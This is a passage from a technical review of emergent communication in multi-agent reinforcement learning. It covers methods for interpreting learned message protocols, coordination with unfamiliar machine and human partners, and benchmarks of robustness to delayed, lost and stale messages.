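Researchers often use reward to judge whether agents listen. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the gain in reward when communication is enabled and describes an example from a predator-and-prey game. One predator finds the prey and broadcasts at step 9, and at step 10 another predator, which cannot see, turns around and heads for the prey. This suggests that the second predator used the message, but only rerunning step 10 without the broadcast would rule out a coincidence. For reward comparisons,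 Lowe and colleagues advise training the team that doesn't communicate without a channel from the start, because a network that has always received messages may fail when they are suddenly replaced with zeros, even if the messages never contained anything useful.

Another remedy is to substitute a real message from a different situation. Zhang and Emu (2026) did this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* with language-model agents that pass internal numerical states to each other instead of text. On a set of school mathematics problems, a message from a different problem lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two models by 6.17 percentage points compared with no message. The right message lowered it by only 1.00 point, so the receiver was using the content. Comparing the right message only with silence would have suggested that the channel hardly mattered, because the 5.17-point gain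 from the right content nearly made up for the harm done by having any message at all. With the larger model, both effects changed sign.

### What messages have turned out to contain

People can easily misinterpret a message even when the receiver clearly uses it. In the game in Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), *How agents see things*, a sender and a receiver see the same two photographs, such as one of a beaver and one of a bayonet. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the receiver has to pick the target. People might naturally expect one of the symbols to mean "beaver".

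The researchers calculated how similar each pair of photographs was in the sender's network, in the receiver's network, and in the original image data, then correlated the three lists of similarities. The sender's and receiver's lists correlated at 0.98, but each agent's list correlated with the image data's list at only 0.33. In one extreme case, the sender's network represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as almost identical.

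Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on photographs still picked the right target 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver had trained on different photographs of the same two concepts, which should have pushed them towards symbols for concepts. These agents still succeeded on noise 87% of the time. In more than 99% of noise pairs, swapping which image was the target changed the sender's preferred symbol. The agents were evidently comparing the two images on some low-level property, perhaps brightness.

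Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) help to explain this in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, which proves, under mild assumptions, that a protocol whose messages lack a consistent meaning can be optimal for picking out a target but not for reconstructing it. For example, "the brighter one" may refer to a beaver in one round and a bayonet in the next. A receiver that sees both candidate pictures can still pick the target, but the message is useless to a receiver that has to draw it.

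Two agents can coordinate perfectly while giving the same symbol different meanings. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues trained agents that took turns sending and receiving and shared no observations except the signal and the reward. Every group learned to coordinate perfectly, but in some groups, a sender that received its own signal would have chosen a different action from the receiver's. This can happen when two agents use a different code in each direction. If "x" stands for state 1 when agent A sends it and state 2 when agent B sends it, every exchange can still succeed. Shared meanings were certain to emerge only in groups of at least three in which every agent interacted with every other. Researchers who find an interpretation that fits one sender and receiver therefore have to check it again for every other pair, and for the same pair with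 the roles reversed.

Chauhan and Bera analysed the codes of the aerial observers in their uncoupled arena, where the learned protocol worked well. For each of 25 trained teams, they built lookup tables that matched the observer's four symbols to possible meanings. The best table for the goal's sector was right 17.6 percentage points more often than always guessing the most common sector. For the direction in which the vehicle had to steer, the gain was 16.7 points. The gains were small for distance (2.1 points) and elapsed time (1.1), and there was no significant gain for whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way.

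Chauhan and Bera conclude that the code mixes sector and steering direction, and call this consistent with their theorem on message content. This overstates the fit, since elsewhere they derive from the theorem that the code should track steering and not the sector label. It is also uncertain whether the code mixes the two. The goal's sector probably largely determines which way the vehicle has to steer, so a code for either one would also reveal something about the other. They recorded messages without replacing any, so they cannot tell which of the two the vehicle responds to.

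A separate decoder that predicted the sector from the symbols was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. Yet the teams nearly always reached the goal. The vehicle can get much more from the code than an outside reader who looks up symbols one at a time, because it receives a new symbol at every decision and can combine it with its own observations.

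Zhang used a similar test on the two agents looking for treasure. A classifier guessed an agent's situation from its learned symbols with 58% accuracy (±5 points), compared with 100% for the engineered code. Zhang compares the 58% with a chance level of 25%, which assumes four equally common situations. If, as seems likely, the situations are the four directions of the engineered code, that baseline is too low. Each agent starts in a fixed corner, and the treasure can never lie beyond that corner, so the directions are not equally common. Always guessing the most common one would then score well above 25%, as it did in Chauhan and Bera's test. The engineered code's perfect score would also show little, because its designer built those categories into it.

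### Tools for interpreting a protocol

To be useful for safety, an interpretation of messages should predict what receivers will do in situations outside the data it was derived from. It should also be causal, meaning that changing a message changes the receiver's behaviour in the way the interpretation implies. Finally, it should cover rare messages, because warnings of serious danger are among the rarest in a well-run fleet or factory.

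Many papers plot messages as points on a plane, with similar messages close together, and look for clusters. Pina and colleagues plot the messages from one successful 13-step episode of the Switch task and illustrate steps 2 to 7. Such a plot can suggest what to test, but one successful episode is unlikely to contain the messages that precede a failure.

**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier, like Zhang's, trained to recover a chosen fact from the messages. It takes little compute to train and gives a numerical score, but it can recover only facts that someone thought to label. Its average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well it classifies rare messages. If alarms make up 0.1% of the traffic, a probe that misclassifies every alarm can still be 99.9% accurate.

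**Decision trees.** Farooq and Iqbal used 100,000 recorded decisions to fit decision trees, like the one for the switch riddle, to their drones' neural policies. The trees apply yes-or-no tests to 50 features that the researchers designed, including the codes received from neighbours. On new recordings, the trees matched the networks' actions 97.9% of the time with these features, but only 78.2% of the time with raw observations.

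Each tree has about 1,800 questions. A single decision passes through at most 15 of them, so an engineer can trace it, but could hardly take in the whole tree. At the average rate of disagreement, the trees would also differ from the networks in about 21 of the 1,000 decisions that five drones make in a 200-step episode. If those differences tend to occur in near-collisions, where they matter most, the average rate would not show it.

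The trees also describe only the receiving side. They can show that a drone turns left after code 37, but not what makes another drone send it. Farooq and Iqbal check, among other properties, whether some teammate sends the "found" code soon after a drone discovers a target, which requires knowing beforehand which of the 128 codes means "found". The trees were 11.6 to 13.6 points less accurate for CommNet and TarMAC, whose messages are continuous numbers.

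Policies that behave differently can yield similar sets of extracted rules. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) extracted rules from independently trained agents on simple control tasks without messages. On average, two rule sets shared 56% of their combined rules, but the policies chose the same action in only 51.4% of new states, no more than expected by chance.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that looks for fixed patterns in messages of several symbols. The algorithm groups messages by a property of the picture that the sender saw, such as its first shape, and finds the positions in each group where the symbol never changes. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in every group, since these cannot distinguish anything. In one protocol, seven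 of ten positions never changed. The other three carried information about the shapes and whether they were filled, but the algorithm found nothing about how the shapes were arranged.

In the tests that produced these tidy rules, receivers picked the right picture only 24% to 36% of the time. On another set of pictures, they succeeded about 95% of the time, but the messages had almost no systematic relation to the pictures' properties, and the algorithm returned separate patterns for single facts such as "skateboarding". So the protocol that was easier to read worked badly. Vanderplaetse and colleagues did not check whether receivers follow the rules. For the first set of pictures, they also dropped any message that made up less than 15% of those sent for a given combination of shapes and arrangement. This removes noise, but it would also remove rare messages that matter, such as an alarm.

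**Decoding from behaviour.** An outside observer, such as an accident investigator, may have only the messages and the agents' movements to work from. In *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, Cope and McBurney (2025) try to recover what the sender saw by assuming that the agents act optimally. Suppose a listener on a 4×4 grid receives 0011 and moves right, right and up. If it wasted no moves, its goal must be in the two right-hand columns and above the bottom row, which leaves six of the 16 cells. Seeing how listeners move after other uses of 0011 narrows the choice further.

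Different meanings can fit the same movements. A listener that moves up may have received "go up" or "go to tile 9", and the two would lead to different behaviour from another starting point. Cope and McBurney's learned decoder identified 12 of 25 goal cells correctly, and 12 of its 13 errors were one cell off. The test used artificial messages, one for each goal, and the decoder had access to the same optimal policy that had produced the movements. The assumption of optimal behaviour fits safety work poorly, because investigators are often looking for situations in which the agents acted badly.

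**Translation.** *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) applies machine translation to learned messages without examples of correct translations. Protocols were easier to translate when the game involved more varied content. A fluent translation can still be wrong, and a reader can't detect the error without testing the translation on the agents.

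| Tool | New situations | Causal | Rare messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots | Seldom tested | No | Often missing from the sample |
| Probes | Tested only on similar data | No | Little effect on the score |
| Decision trees | 97.9% agreement in the same simulator | Not without tests on the original network | Few examples to learn from |
| Automated rule detection | Rules not tested | No | May be filtered out |
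| Decoding from behaviour | Several meanings may remain | Assumed, not tested | Needs recorded examples |
| Replacing messages | Only the situations tried | Yes | Can be inserted deliberately |

### Do probes find meaning or only correlates?

Critics object that a probe shows what a message correlates with, not what it means. The matrix games support this objection. A probe on those symbols would have predicted the sender's next action better than chance, and someone could easily have reported that the symbols announced the agent's plans, even though no partner treated them that way. If the meaning of a learned message lies in how receivers respond to it, a probe that never involves the receiver cannot establish that meaning.

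Researchers can use interventions to test a probe's finding on the receiver. In Chauhan and Bera's arena, an experimenter could put the vehicle where driving to the right-hand sector requires a left turn. The observer's symbols for "right-hand sector" and "turn right" would then produce different movements. Inserting each symbol and recording where the vehicle goes would show which reading is correct, or whether the correct reading depends on the vehicle's position.

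Interventions have limits too. The inserted message may contradict everything else the receiver observes, for example by reporting a truck on a road that the car can see is empty. The receiver may respond differently to such a contradiction than to a genuine warning. Taking messages from situations that would look the same to the receiver reduces this problem, but an intervention still shows only what one message does in one situation. Liu also tests the effect of symbols by intervention in a designed task, and does not claim that the symbols have a meaning in natural language.

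Interventions are most useful for rare messages, because the experimenter does not have to wait for one to occur. If a team sends an alarm in one episode out of 10,000, an experimenter needs to record about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An experimenter who already knows the alarm exists can insert it in a single episode. *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026) perturbs individual bits of ten-bit messages to find out how the messages encode meaning, and classifies any bit that is on more than 90% of the time as constant. A bit that switches off only in an emergency would be classified as constant, so the bits that seem constant are worth testing too.

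An experimenter can test every message if the set of symbols is small. Each of Farooq and Iqbal's drones can receive 128 different codes from a neighbour, so testing every code in 1,000 situations takes 128,000 runs of a small network. If four neighbours send at once, there are about 268 million combinations for each situation. A CommNet message of 50 numbers has more than $10^{15}$ versions even if each number can take only two values. For channels this large, an experimenter can test only a sample of messages and will miss any dangerous message outside it.

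## Tests with unfamiliar partners, machine and human

Even if engineers work out what every symbol does in one team, that knowledge may be useless for the next team trained on the same task. Suppose two teams learn the task from the earlier example, in which a lookout warns a car about a road that is clear 70% of the time. Team A's lookout sends 1 when the road is blocked and 0 when it is clear, while team B's does the reverse. Both teams get every decision right. But if A's lookout works with B's car, the car brakes whenever the road is clear and drives on whenever it is blocked. If the car ignored the messages and always drove on, it would be right 70% of the time.

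Chance decides which code a team learns, so separately trained lookouts and cars agree only about half the time. Agreement is rarer with more symbols. With four symbols for four situations, a randomly matched sender and receiver understand each other in one of the four situations on average, and in 9 of the 24 possible combinations they agree on none.

Researchers measure how well agents work with unfamiliar partners by comparing self-play, in which agents work with the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which their partners come from a separate training run. They call success with unfamiliar partners, without joint practice, zero-shot coordination. Incompatible codes are one obstacle to it, but agents can also fail when they exchange no messages. In an example from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), one agent has learned always to pick the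 green card and another always to pick the purple one, so their choices don't match.

### Swapping partners between 25 teams

Chauhan and Bera ran a cross-play test in their uncoupled arena, pairing the aerial observer from each of 25 training runs with the ground vehicles from the other 24, for 600 ordered pairs. The success rate fell from 98.0% in self-play to 14.4% in cross-play. The scripted vehicle that guesses a sector succeeds 24% of the time, so messages from an unfamiliar observer were worse than no messages.

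Translation tables helped little. The best single table for each pair closed 17.3% of the gap, which would bring success to about 0.29. Part of this gain is probably an artefact, because a control with scrambled tables closed 8.6%. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, Chauhan and Bera conclude that the best relabelling leaves at least 77% of the gap.

Their relabelling theorem allows labels to vary with context, so they also tried a separate table for each of four contexts. This did slightly worse than a single table, which they attribute to a lack of data. Episodes end when the vehicle reaches the goal, so an average pair had about 1,270 and 480 recorded steps for two of the contexts but only nine and two for the others. The tables for those last two contexts therefore fitted noise. They think the theorem still holds and that the arena cannot test it, but they acknowledge that they have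 not proved that a lack of data explains the result.

Sparse data may explain why four tables did worse than one, but it probably doesn't explain why so much of the gap remained, since the two well-recorded contexts contained more than 99% of the steps. The gap more likely remained because the arena does not meet the theorem's conditions. The engineered sender lost almost nothing with 2 bits, so the channel does not seem too narrow, and having four similar sectors makes it likely that different codes perform equally well. One observer could name the sector while another gives steering directions, and relabelling the messages cannot convert "third sector" into "turn left".

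These unfamiliar partners were also closely matched, with the same algorithm, networks and task. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a harder test, inter-algorithm cross-play, in which the partners were trained by different methods. That is closer to real traffic, where autonomous vehicles will have to deal with vehicles from other manufacturers (Cui, 2024, *Communication and Generalization in Multi-Agent Learning*).

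Being able to reason about a partner does not remove the problem either. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models devised conventions for a game in which Alice signals to Bob which lever is correct. DeepSeek V3.2 proposed that Alice signal "square" if the correct lever is the same as the last known one and "circle" if it has changed. This works perfectly if Bob has the same plan, but the most common strategies of DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were incompatible with one another.

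### Randomising the channel

One remedy is to make fixed meanings useless during training. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, used a game with a teacher, a student and five symbols. Each episode begins with a demonstration, in which both agents see the same three items in turn and the teacher sends a symbol with each. The teacher alone then sees one of the items again and sends a final symbol, and the student has to use it to identify the item. After ordinary training, six agents were perfect in self-play but got only 39% right with strangers, compared with 33% for guessing. They had settled on fixed codes and ignored the demonstration.

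The first version of the remedy, channel permutation, shuffles the five symbols at the start of each training episode and applies the same shuffle to everything the teacher sends. If the shuffle turns 2 into 5, the student receives 5 in both the demonstration and the final message. In the next episode 2 may arrive as 4, so memorising a fixed meaning for each symbol fails, but remembering which symbol accompanied which item in the demonstration always works. Agents trained this way got 96% right with unfamiliar partners.

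The second version, message mutation, replaces individual symbols at random. When the software replaced each symbol with 30% probability, accuracy with strangers was 98%. When it replaced every symbol, accuracy fell to 49%, because the teachers never learned to give different items different symbols. Mutation's small lead over permutation is little evidence that it works better, because the mutation experiments used only three agents at each setting and their training included extra penalties for departing from the demonstrated code.

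Cope and Schoots also tested each student with an artificial teacher that used a random code. Students trained by either method followed such codes almost perfectly. Teachers trained with permutation could not adapt to an imposed code, but they didn't need to, because a student that learns from the demonstration can follow any consistent teacher.

The method depends on that demonstration. If a shuffled channel carried only a single symbol, each of the five symbols would be equally likely to arrive whatever the teacher meant, and the student would learn nothing. Two cars approaching a blind corner have no time for a demonstration and no shared view in which to give one. Full permutation is a form of other-play, a more general method that trains agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* points out that other-play leaves agents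 in its card game with no signal to coordinate on. The paper's own method lets each agent see what the other is attending to, which gives them a cue that needs no prior agreement.

### Tying messages to what agents see

Agents need less prior agreement if their messages resemble what they describe. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) had agents communicate by drawing. The sender saw a picture and drew a few straight strokes, and the receiver had to pick the matching picture out of ten. The two agents saw different examples of the same class, such as two handwritten sevens, so copying the exact image would not have been enough.

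Kim trained 16 separate groups, in which every agent both drew and interpreted, and then tested each group's drawings on receivers from the other groups. When each group was a single agent communicating with itself, receivers from other groups interpreted its drawings of digits correctly 22.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In groups of 256, the rate was 89.8%, close to the 95% that agents achieved within their own group. Larger groups helped less with colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Success with receivers from other groups rose from 15.7% to 46.0% in groups of 64, while success within a group was 60%.

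Kim argues that private quirks stop helping when an agent has many partners, which leaves the object's visible shape as the common reference. In support of this, drawings from larger groups more closely resembled reference sketches made only to look like the pictures, and agents whose drawings were closer to those sketches did better with unfamiliar partners. Success with unfamiliar partners improved much more slowly when one receiver trained with many senders, or one sender with many receivers, so variety was needed on both sides.

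Large groups would probably not help as much with arbitrary symbols, because two large groups could settle on different codes. Drawing also suits shapes better than intentions. A sketch can look like a truck, but "I am about to brake" is harder to draw without some convention. Even the largest groups produced drawings that remained highly abstract to people, although unfamiliar agents interpreted them very well.

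### Teaching agents a human language

Agents that learn ordinary words should understand each other, because people have already agreed on what those words mean. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues tested this in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a predator-and-prey game on an 18×18 grid where each of four agents sees only the 5×5 area around it. A program with fixed rules turned each observation into a short description, such as "Prey North". While learning to hunt by trial and error, the agents also learned to produce these descriptions and to match other agents' descriptions to what they described.

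After training, the researchers mixed agents from different runs, from teams with one newcomer to teams of four agents that had never trained together, and ran 25,000 episodes for each mixture. Agents with the taught language had the highest success rate in every mixture, and mixing lowered it only moderately. The success rate fell more for agents that had invented their own continuous messages. It barely fell for silent teams, which suggests that much of the loss in the other teams came from misread messages rather than incompatible movement habits. But the comparison can't fully separate these two causes, since agents that communicate may also develop more specialised habits.

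A version that requires less change to an existing system did not give the same benefit. Its agents sent four unnamed numbers, which training pushed towards a language network's encoding of the correct description. These agents lost about as much from being mixed with unfamiliar partners as agents without any language. A vector near the encoding of "Prey North" can still differ from it in ways that only the original partners have learned to handle.

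Most of this gain comes from using a vocabulary that people fixed. Toquebiau and colleagues chose words for the facts that matter in each task, which requires knowledge that a learned protocol is supposed to make unnecessary. Agents that trained with messages written by the rule-based program did about as well as those that learned to write their own. Language training improved performance even in teams that sent no messages, so the messages alone do not account for the higher scores in the main comparison.

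### People as partners

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) asked whether people could learn codes that agents had developed among themselves. In their first experiment, a parent searched a grid for a lost child, and the child reported its location with one numbered token. Each participant worked with one AI agent and played 20 trials in each role. A trial ended when the parent reached the child or after 20 steps. The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept 76 after excluding those who had incomplete sessions or failed attention checks.

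Half of the participants used prototype tokens, which are learned vectors that each stand for a patch of the grid. Tokens with similar vectors tend to stand for nearby patches, and the screen showed them arranged by similarity. The other half used arbitrary tokens in the same screen positions, but with meanings shuffled separately for each person, so a token's meaning could not be inferred from its neighbours.

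The parent needed an average of 12.74 steps with prototype tokens and 13.64 with arbitrary ones (p = 0.017). The benefit came from the trials in which the person was the child and chose the token, where the averages were 13.09 and 14.54. There was no significant difference when people interpreted the agent's tokens. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent keeps exploring after a misleading message, whereas an agent does not.

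People's choices also sped up more with practice when they used prototype tokens, but the number of steps did not measurably improve over the trials. The result mainly shows that a layout with a spatial pattern is easier to use than a shuffled one. The experiment did not include a hand-designed alternative, such as tokens placed directly on a map of the grid or labelled "top left" and "centre".

The second experiment put one person in Traffic Junction with five to nine agent-controlled cars. No driver could see the other cars. The analysis covered 126 of 142 recruits, divided among three message frequencies.

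| Agents' message frequency | Trials without a collision | Average progress | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 74.6% | 11.23 | 1.12 s |
| About half of the steps | 80.1% | 11.74 | 0.98 s |
| About 30% of the steps | 79.1% | 11.57 | 1.16 s |

Fewer messages helped people, but in teams made up only of agents, success rose slightly with message frequency, from 93.1% to 95.9%. A frequency tuned on agents alone can therefore be wrong for a mixed team. The human effect is modest, and the reported significance (p = 0.026) assumes that the 2,408 trials were independent, although each person contributed about 19 of them. Participants also never had to learn the code, because a translation program turned the messages into warning triangles that showed where other cars might be. The experiment therefore tested how often to warn people more than whether they could read a learned protocol.

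In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) block off parts of the state space during training so that agents encounter many kinds of imperfect partner. They report strong results with human partners. A team of humans and machines needs this adaptability as well as a shared vocabulary, because a driver who understands a warning may still react later than any partner the machines trained with.

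### When a readable message is also a faithful one

A message is readable if people can understand it, and faithful if the receiving agent acts on the meaning that people find in it. Even a message in ordinary words can be readable without being faithful. Suppose a sender reports prey as "north and east" when a teammate is close by and as "east and north" when none is, and the receiver has learned to hold back after the first version. A person reading the log would think the two reports meant the same thing and miss that the word order determined the receiver's action.

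*Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) reports a clear case of such a gap. A sender described a photograph with one of 2,048 symbols, and a receiver had to pick that photograph out of 128. Agents that shared a vision network succeeded 92.8% of the time on photographs, and still succeeded 84.7% of the time in a repeat of Bouchacourt and Baroni's noise test, compared with 0.8% for guessing.

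The researchers then showed the sender and receiver differently cropped, recoloured and blurred versions of each training picture, which made low-level details an unreliable basis for a code. With separate vision networks, success on photographs was 81.5%, about ten points lower than without the altered pictures, and success on noise fell to chance. The symbols now seemed to correspond to recognisable themes, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors.

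Passing the noise test rules out only one kind of unfaithful label. For example, one symbol seemed to denote mammals in grass, but the receiver may have been responding mainly to the grass. An experimenter could test this by sending the receiver that symbol and having it choose between a mammal indoors and an empty lawn.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, make messages readable by design. They assign a long vector to each object, attribute and value. The sender combines these vectors by fixed arithmetic, for example to represent an object's "position = 3", and anyone with the same vector dictionaries can reverse it. In a foraging task, the decoded messages matched the sender's observations almost perfectly. The encoding is separate from policy training, which Song and colleagues list as a limitation. For safety this is an advantage, because training for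 reward cannot gradually change what the sender's vectors mean.

Each receiver combines incoming messages with its own and passes the result through a trained network, which may ignore most of the content. An accident investigator could therefore establish that a sender reported a truck, but not whether the receiver's decision depended on the report.

To test how agents respond to messages, Toquebiau and colleagues put trained agents in an empty grid, sent them a direction word and compared their action probabilities with those after no message. The agents generally became more likely to move in the announced direction. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already tended to move left. This is good evidence that the direction words affect behaviour as intended in a simple setting, but the test cannot rule out that the agents also use other parts of a message.

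To test whether receivers act on a message's meaning, an experimenter would have to vary meaning and wording separately. With the receiver's observation held fixed, rewording a message without changing its meaning should not change the receiver's action, but changing one important word should change it as the new meaning implies. These are causal influence tests with messages chosen for their meaning. They cover only the differences in wording that someone thinks to try, so a stronger test would replace the sender. After training, a person or a rule-based program would write messages stating the same facts without seeing the original sender's wording. If the team's success rate fell, the receivers must have relied on something that readers of the log would miss, such as word order or timing.

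Toquebiau and colleagues had such a program, but used its messages only in teams that had trained with them from the start. Their mixed teams are closer to the test, because the newcomers had learned the same vocabulary separately, though they also moved differently. If a team did equally well after the program replaced the learned sender, even in rare and dangerous situations, engineers could use the program instead.

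## Stress tests with delayed, lost and stale messages

Agents trained together can still misinterpret each other's messages if the communication link changes. Most simulators deliver every message complete and on time, unlike radios. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) puts ordinary message loss between robots at 5% to 30% and delays at 50 to 500 milliseconds. Wittner calls such imperfections important but little studied.

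### Faults of a real link

Radio links can fail in several ways:

- Delay: a message arrives late. At 500 milliseconds, Bansal and Gangwani's agents act on information that is 10 to 15 decisions old.
- Independent loss: each message has the same chance of disappearing, whatever happened to the one before.
- Bursty loss: messages disappear in runs, for example while a building blocks the signal.
- Reduced bandwidth: the link carries fewer bits than the agents trained with.
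- Clock drift: the agents disagree about the time, so one agent's "now" is another's past.
- Stale data: a receiver keeps using an old report because nothing has replaced it.

Two links with the same average loss can differ greatly in how often they lose many messages in a row. If a link loses 20% of messages independently, it loses ten in a row about once in ten million tries. The Gilbert–Elliott model, a standard model of losses that come in bursts, switches the link between a good and a bad state. In Bansal and Gangwani's version, the link loses 95% of messages in the bad state, so a bad state that lasts for ten messages loses all ten about 60% of the time.

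Delay also changes how a team behaves, because each agent reacts to what the others did earlier. For example, two cars that use old speed reports to adjust the gap between them can keep overcorrecting. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) concludes that such systems often need communication and control to be designed together.

### How a missing message can pass for a real one

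A policy trained on a perfect channel has never had to act on a missing message. When a message is lost, the network still needs an input, and researchers usually fill it with zeros. In the earlier example, team A's lookout sends 1 when the road is blocked and 0 when it is clear. If a warning is lost and replaced with 0, the car drives on. Team B learned the opposite code, so its car brakes. The code a team happens to learn therefore also determines whether a lost message is dangerous or only causes a delay. An engineer would choose the code that makes the car stop when a message is missing.

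Late messages are harder to notice than lost ones because they look like ordinary messages. *CoDe* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods on StarCraft battles with a fixed delay of five decision steps, with delays that varied around five, and with messages that never arrived. It reports that a team can do worse with late messages than with none.

### AgentComm-Bench

Bansal and Gangwani's benchmark puts four agents on a 20×20 grid and applies each fault at 11 levels, with 30 episodes per condition. In the navigation task, a coordinator sends each agent three waypoints in turn, and the score is the share of waypoints the team reaches within 50 steps. In the perception task, the agents merge their object detections into one map. The score, F1, combines the share of detections that are real with the share of objects found.

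| Fault at its most severe | Waypoints reached | Perception F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 95.8 |
| 500 ms delay | 65.8% | 95.8 |
| Clocks up to 10 steps apart | 52.2% | 95.8 |
| 80% of messages lost | 10.0% | 95.8 |
| No bandwidth left | 3.6% | 95.8 |
| Data not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% | 14.0 |
| Agents that never communicate | 3.6% | 95.8 |

The waypoint messages are hand-coded. Each is a list of 400 numbers with a single 1 marking the target cell, and fixed rules steer the agents towards it. The benchmark therefore measures how much agents lose by depending on messages, but it can't show how learned codes fail. Bansal and Gangwani expect that learned policies may respond differently, especially to timing faults.

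The navigation results also exaggerate the harm from lost messages, because an agent that receives nothing apparently wanders at random. A waypoint stays valid until the agent reaches it, and even at 80% loss a message gets through every five steps on average, so an agent that remembered its last waypoint should still reach most waypoints. The difference between stale data and no communication, nine waypoints out of 360 against 13, is too small to be meaningful.

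Lost messages did not harm perception, because the agents did equally well without any messages. Wrong content did harm it, because the software gives each cell of the merged map the highest value that any agent reports. One false detection therefore puts an object on the map, and no number of correct reports can remove it. An attacker could exploit the same rule. Data only four steps old reduced F1 to 14.0, and so did corrupting up to 40% of the observations. Bansal and Gangwani suggest a "circuit breaker" that stops merging when the channel degrades.

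They also tested sending every message twice. If each copy has an independent probability $p$ of being lost, both disappear with probability $p^2$. At 80% loss,

$$0.8^2=0.64,$$

so 36% of messages get through instead of 20%. The share of waypoints reached rose from 10.0% to 21.9%. At 40% loss, where only 16% of messages lose both copies, it rose from 55.0% to 86.1%. With bursts at the same average loss, the improvement was only from 58.3% to 68.3%, because a bad state usually swallows both copies.

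Sending two copies doubles the traffic, which could cause further losses on a shared radio channel, an effect the benchmark does not model. When Bansal and Gangwani held traffic constant, each copy had room for only half of the 400 numbers, and agents reached 34.2% of waypoints on a perfect channel. But this trade-off arises because the messages are encoded inefficiently. Identifying one of 400 cells takes 9 bits, while sending 400 numbers at 32-bit precision takes 12,800. A compact code, whether learned or engineered, would leave room for more copies. Even 21 copies of the 9-bit message would need only 189 bits, before packet headers, and if each copy had an independent 80% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all of them would be below 1%.

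### Tests on trained policies

Farooq and Iqbal tested their search-and-rescue agents, which send 4-bit codes through a learned gate, on a faulty channel. The agents kept 85% of their normal performance when 20% of messages were lost, 78% when losses came in bursts, and 85% to 92% with delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds. But they normally succeeded in only 38.8% of episodes, so their success rate was about 33% at 20% loss and 30% with bursts. Agents that sent no messages succeeded in 13.8% of episodes, so the communicating agents kept about 77% of the benefit of communication at 20% loss and 66% with bursts.

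That is a respectable result, but the paper reports it in one sentence, without a curve, and does not state how many milliseconds a grid step lasts. The gate may also make bursts of message loss more harmful, because these agents send almost nothing during routine movement and many messages when they discover a target. A burst at that moment could remove most of the episode's important messages.

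Gao and colleagues trained agents with random message delays of one to five steps. They used four mixes of short and long delays, with four seeds for each. In one StarCraft battle, their agents won 92.2% of the time with the easiest mix and 73.4% with the hardest. The best competing method, which was not designed for delays, fell from 66.4% to 44.5%.

Agents can apparently cope with a different mix of delays from the one they trained on. In a navigation task, agents trained on the easiest mix scored −1.93 on the hardest, almost the same as agents trained on that mix (−1.89). But every mix had the same maximum delay of five steps and every message eventually arrived, so longer delays and lost messages remain untested.

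**Message loss during training.** *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* compares policies trained with different amounts of message loss. Its main test imitates a radio signal that fades with distance, so messages fail between agents that are too far apart. Heavier loss settings shorten the range, and at the heaviest setting agents receive almost no messages. The table gives average rewards in two tasks (higher is better).

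| Training | Tag, perfect channel | Tag, heavy loss | Adversary, perfect channel | Adversary, heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect channel | 75.9 | 1.5 | −6.7 | −45.3 |
| 20% of messages dropped | 70.3 | 68.7 | −6.8 | −27.3 |
| 80% of messages dropped | 72.1 | 71.4 | −6.7 | −6.8 |
| No messages | 5.2 | 71.2 | −75.5 | −7.8 |
| The paper's full method | 134.7 | 138.0 | −5.8 | −8.8 |

The first row is the clearest evidence in this literature that a policy trained on a perfect channel can perform far worse on an imperfect one. In the Tag task, the policy's reward had already fallen to 19.5 at the lightest setting.

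The agents in the fourth row don't communicate, so they should score the same on any channel, yet they did far better as the channel got worse. The most likely explanation is that they trained with empty message inputs and then received real messages in the test. If so, they had the opposite problem to the agents in the first row, and their scores under heavy loss are the fair measure of performance without communication.

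Compared with using silent agents, dropping messages in training helped less than it seems to. In Tag, agents trained this way only matched silent ones, and communication had added little to begin with (75.9 against 71.2). In Adversary, agents trained with 20% of messages dropped did much worse than silent ones under heavy loss. The full method, which rewards agents for acting on messages that arrive and penalizes dependence on lost ones, does even better in Tag when almost no messages arrive, so most of its lead must come from something other than the messages.

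The paper also tests bursty loss. This had relatively little effect on the policies trained with dropped messages, but the score of the policy trained on a perfect channel fell from 75.9 to 54.4 in Tag and from 51.0 to 27.9 in another task. The paper nonetheless describes the effects as relatively insignificant. Episodes lasted only 25 steps, which the paper acknowledges may be too short to show the effect of long outages.

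Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, tested a policy with a fallback for when messages stop. Each agent senses only its nearest neighbour and receives learned messages from the others. It plans a short sequence of moves, makes the first one, and revises the rest at the next step. If messages stop, the agent continues from its earlier plan, adjusted to what it can sense for itself.

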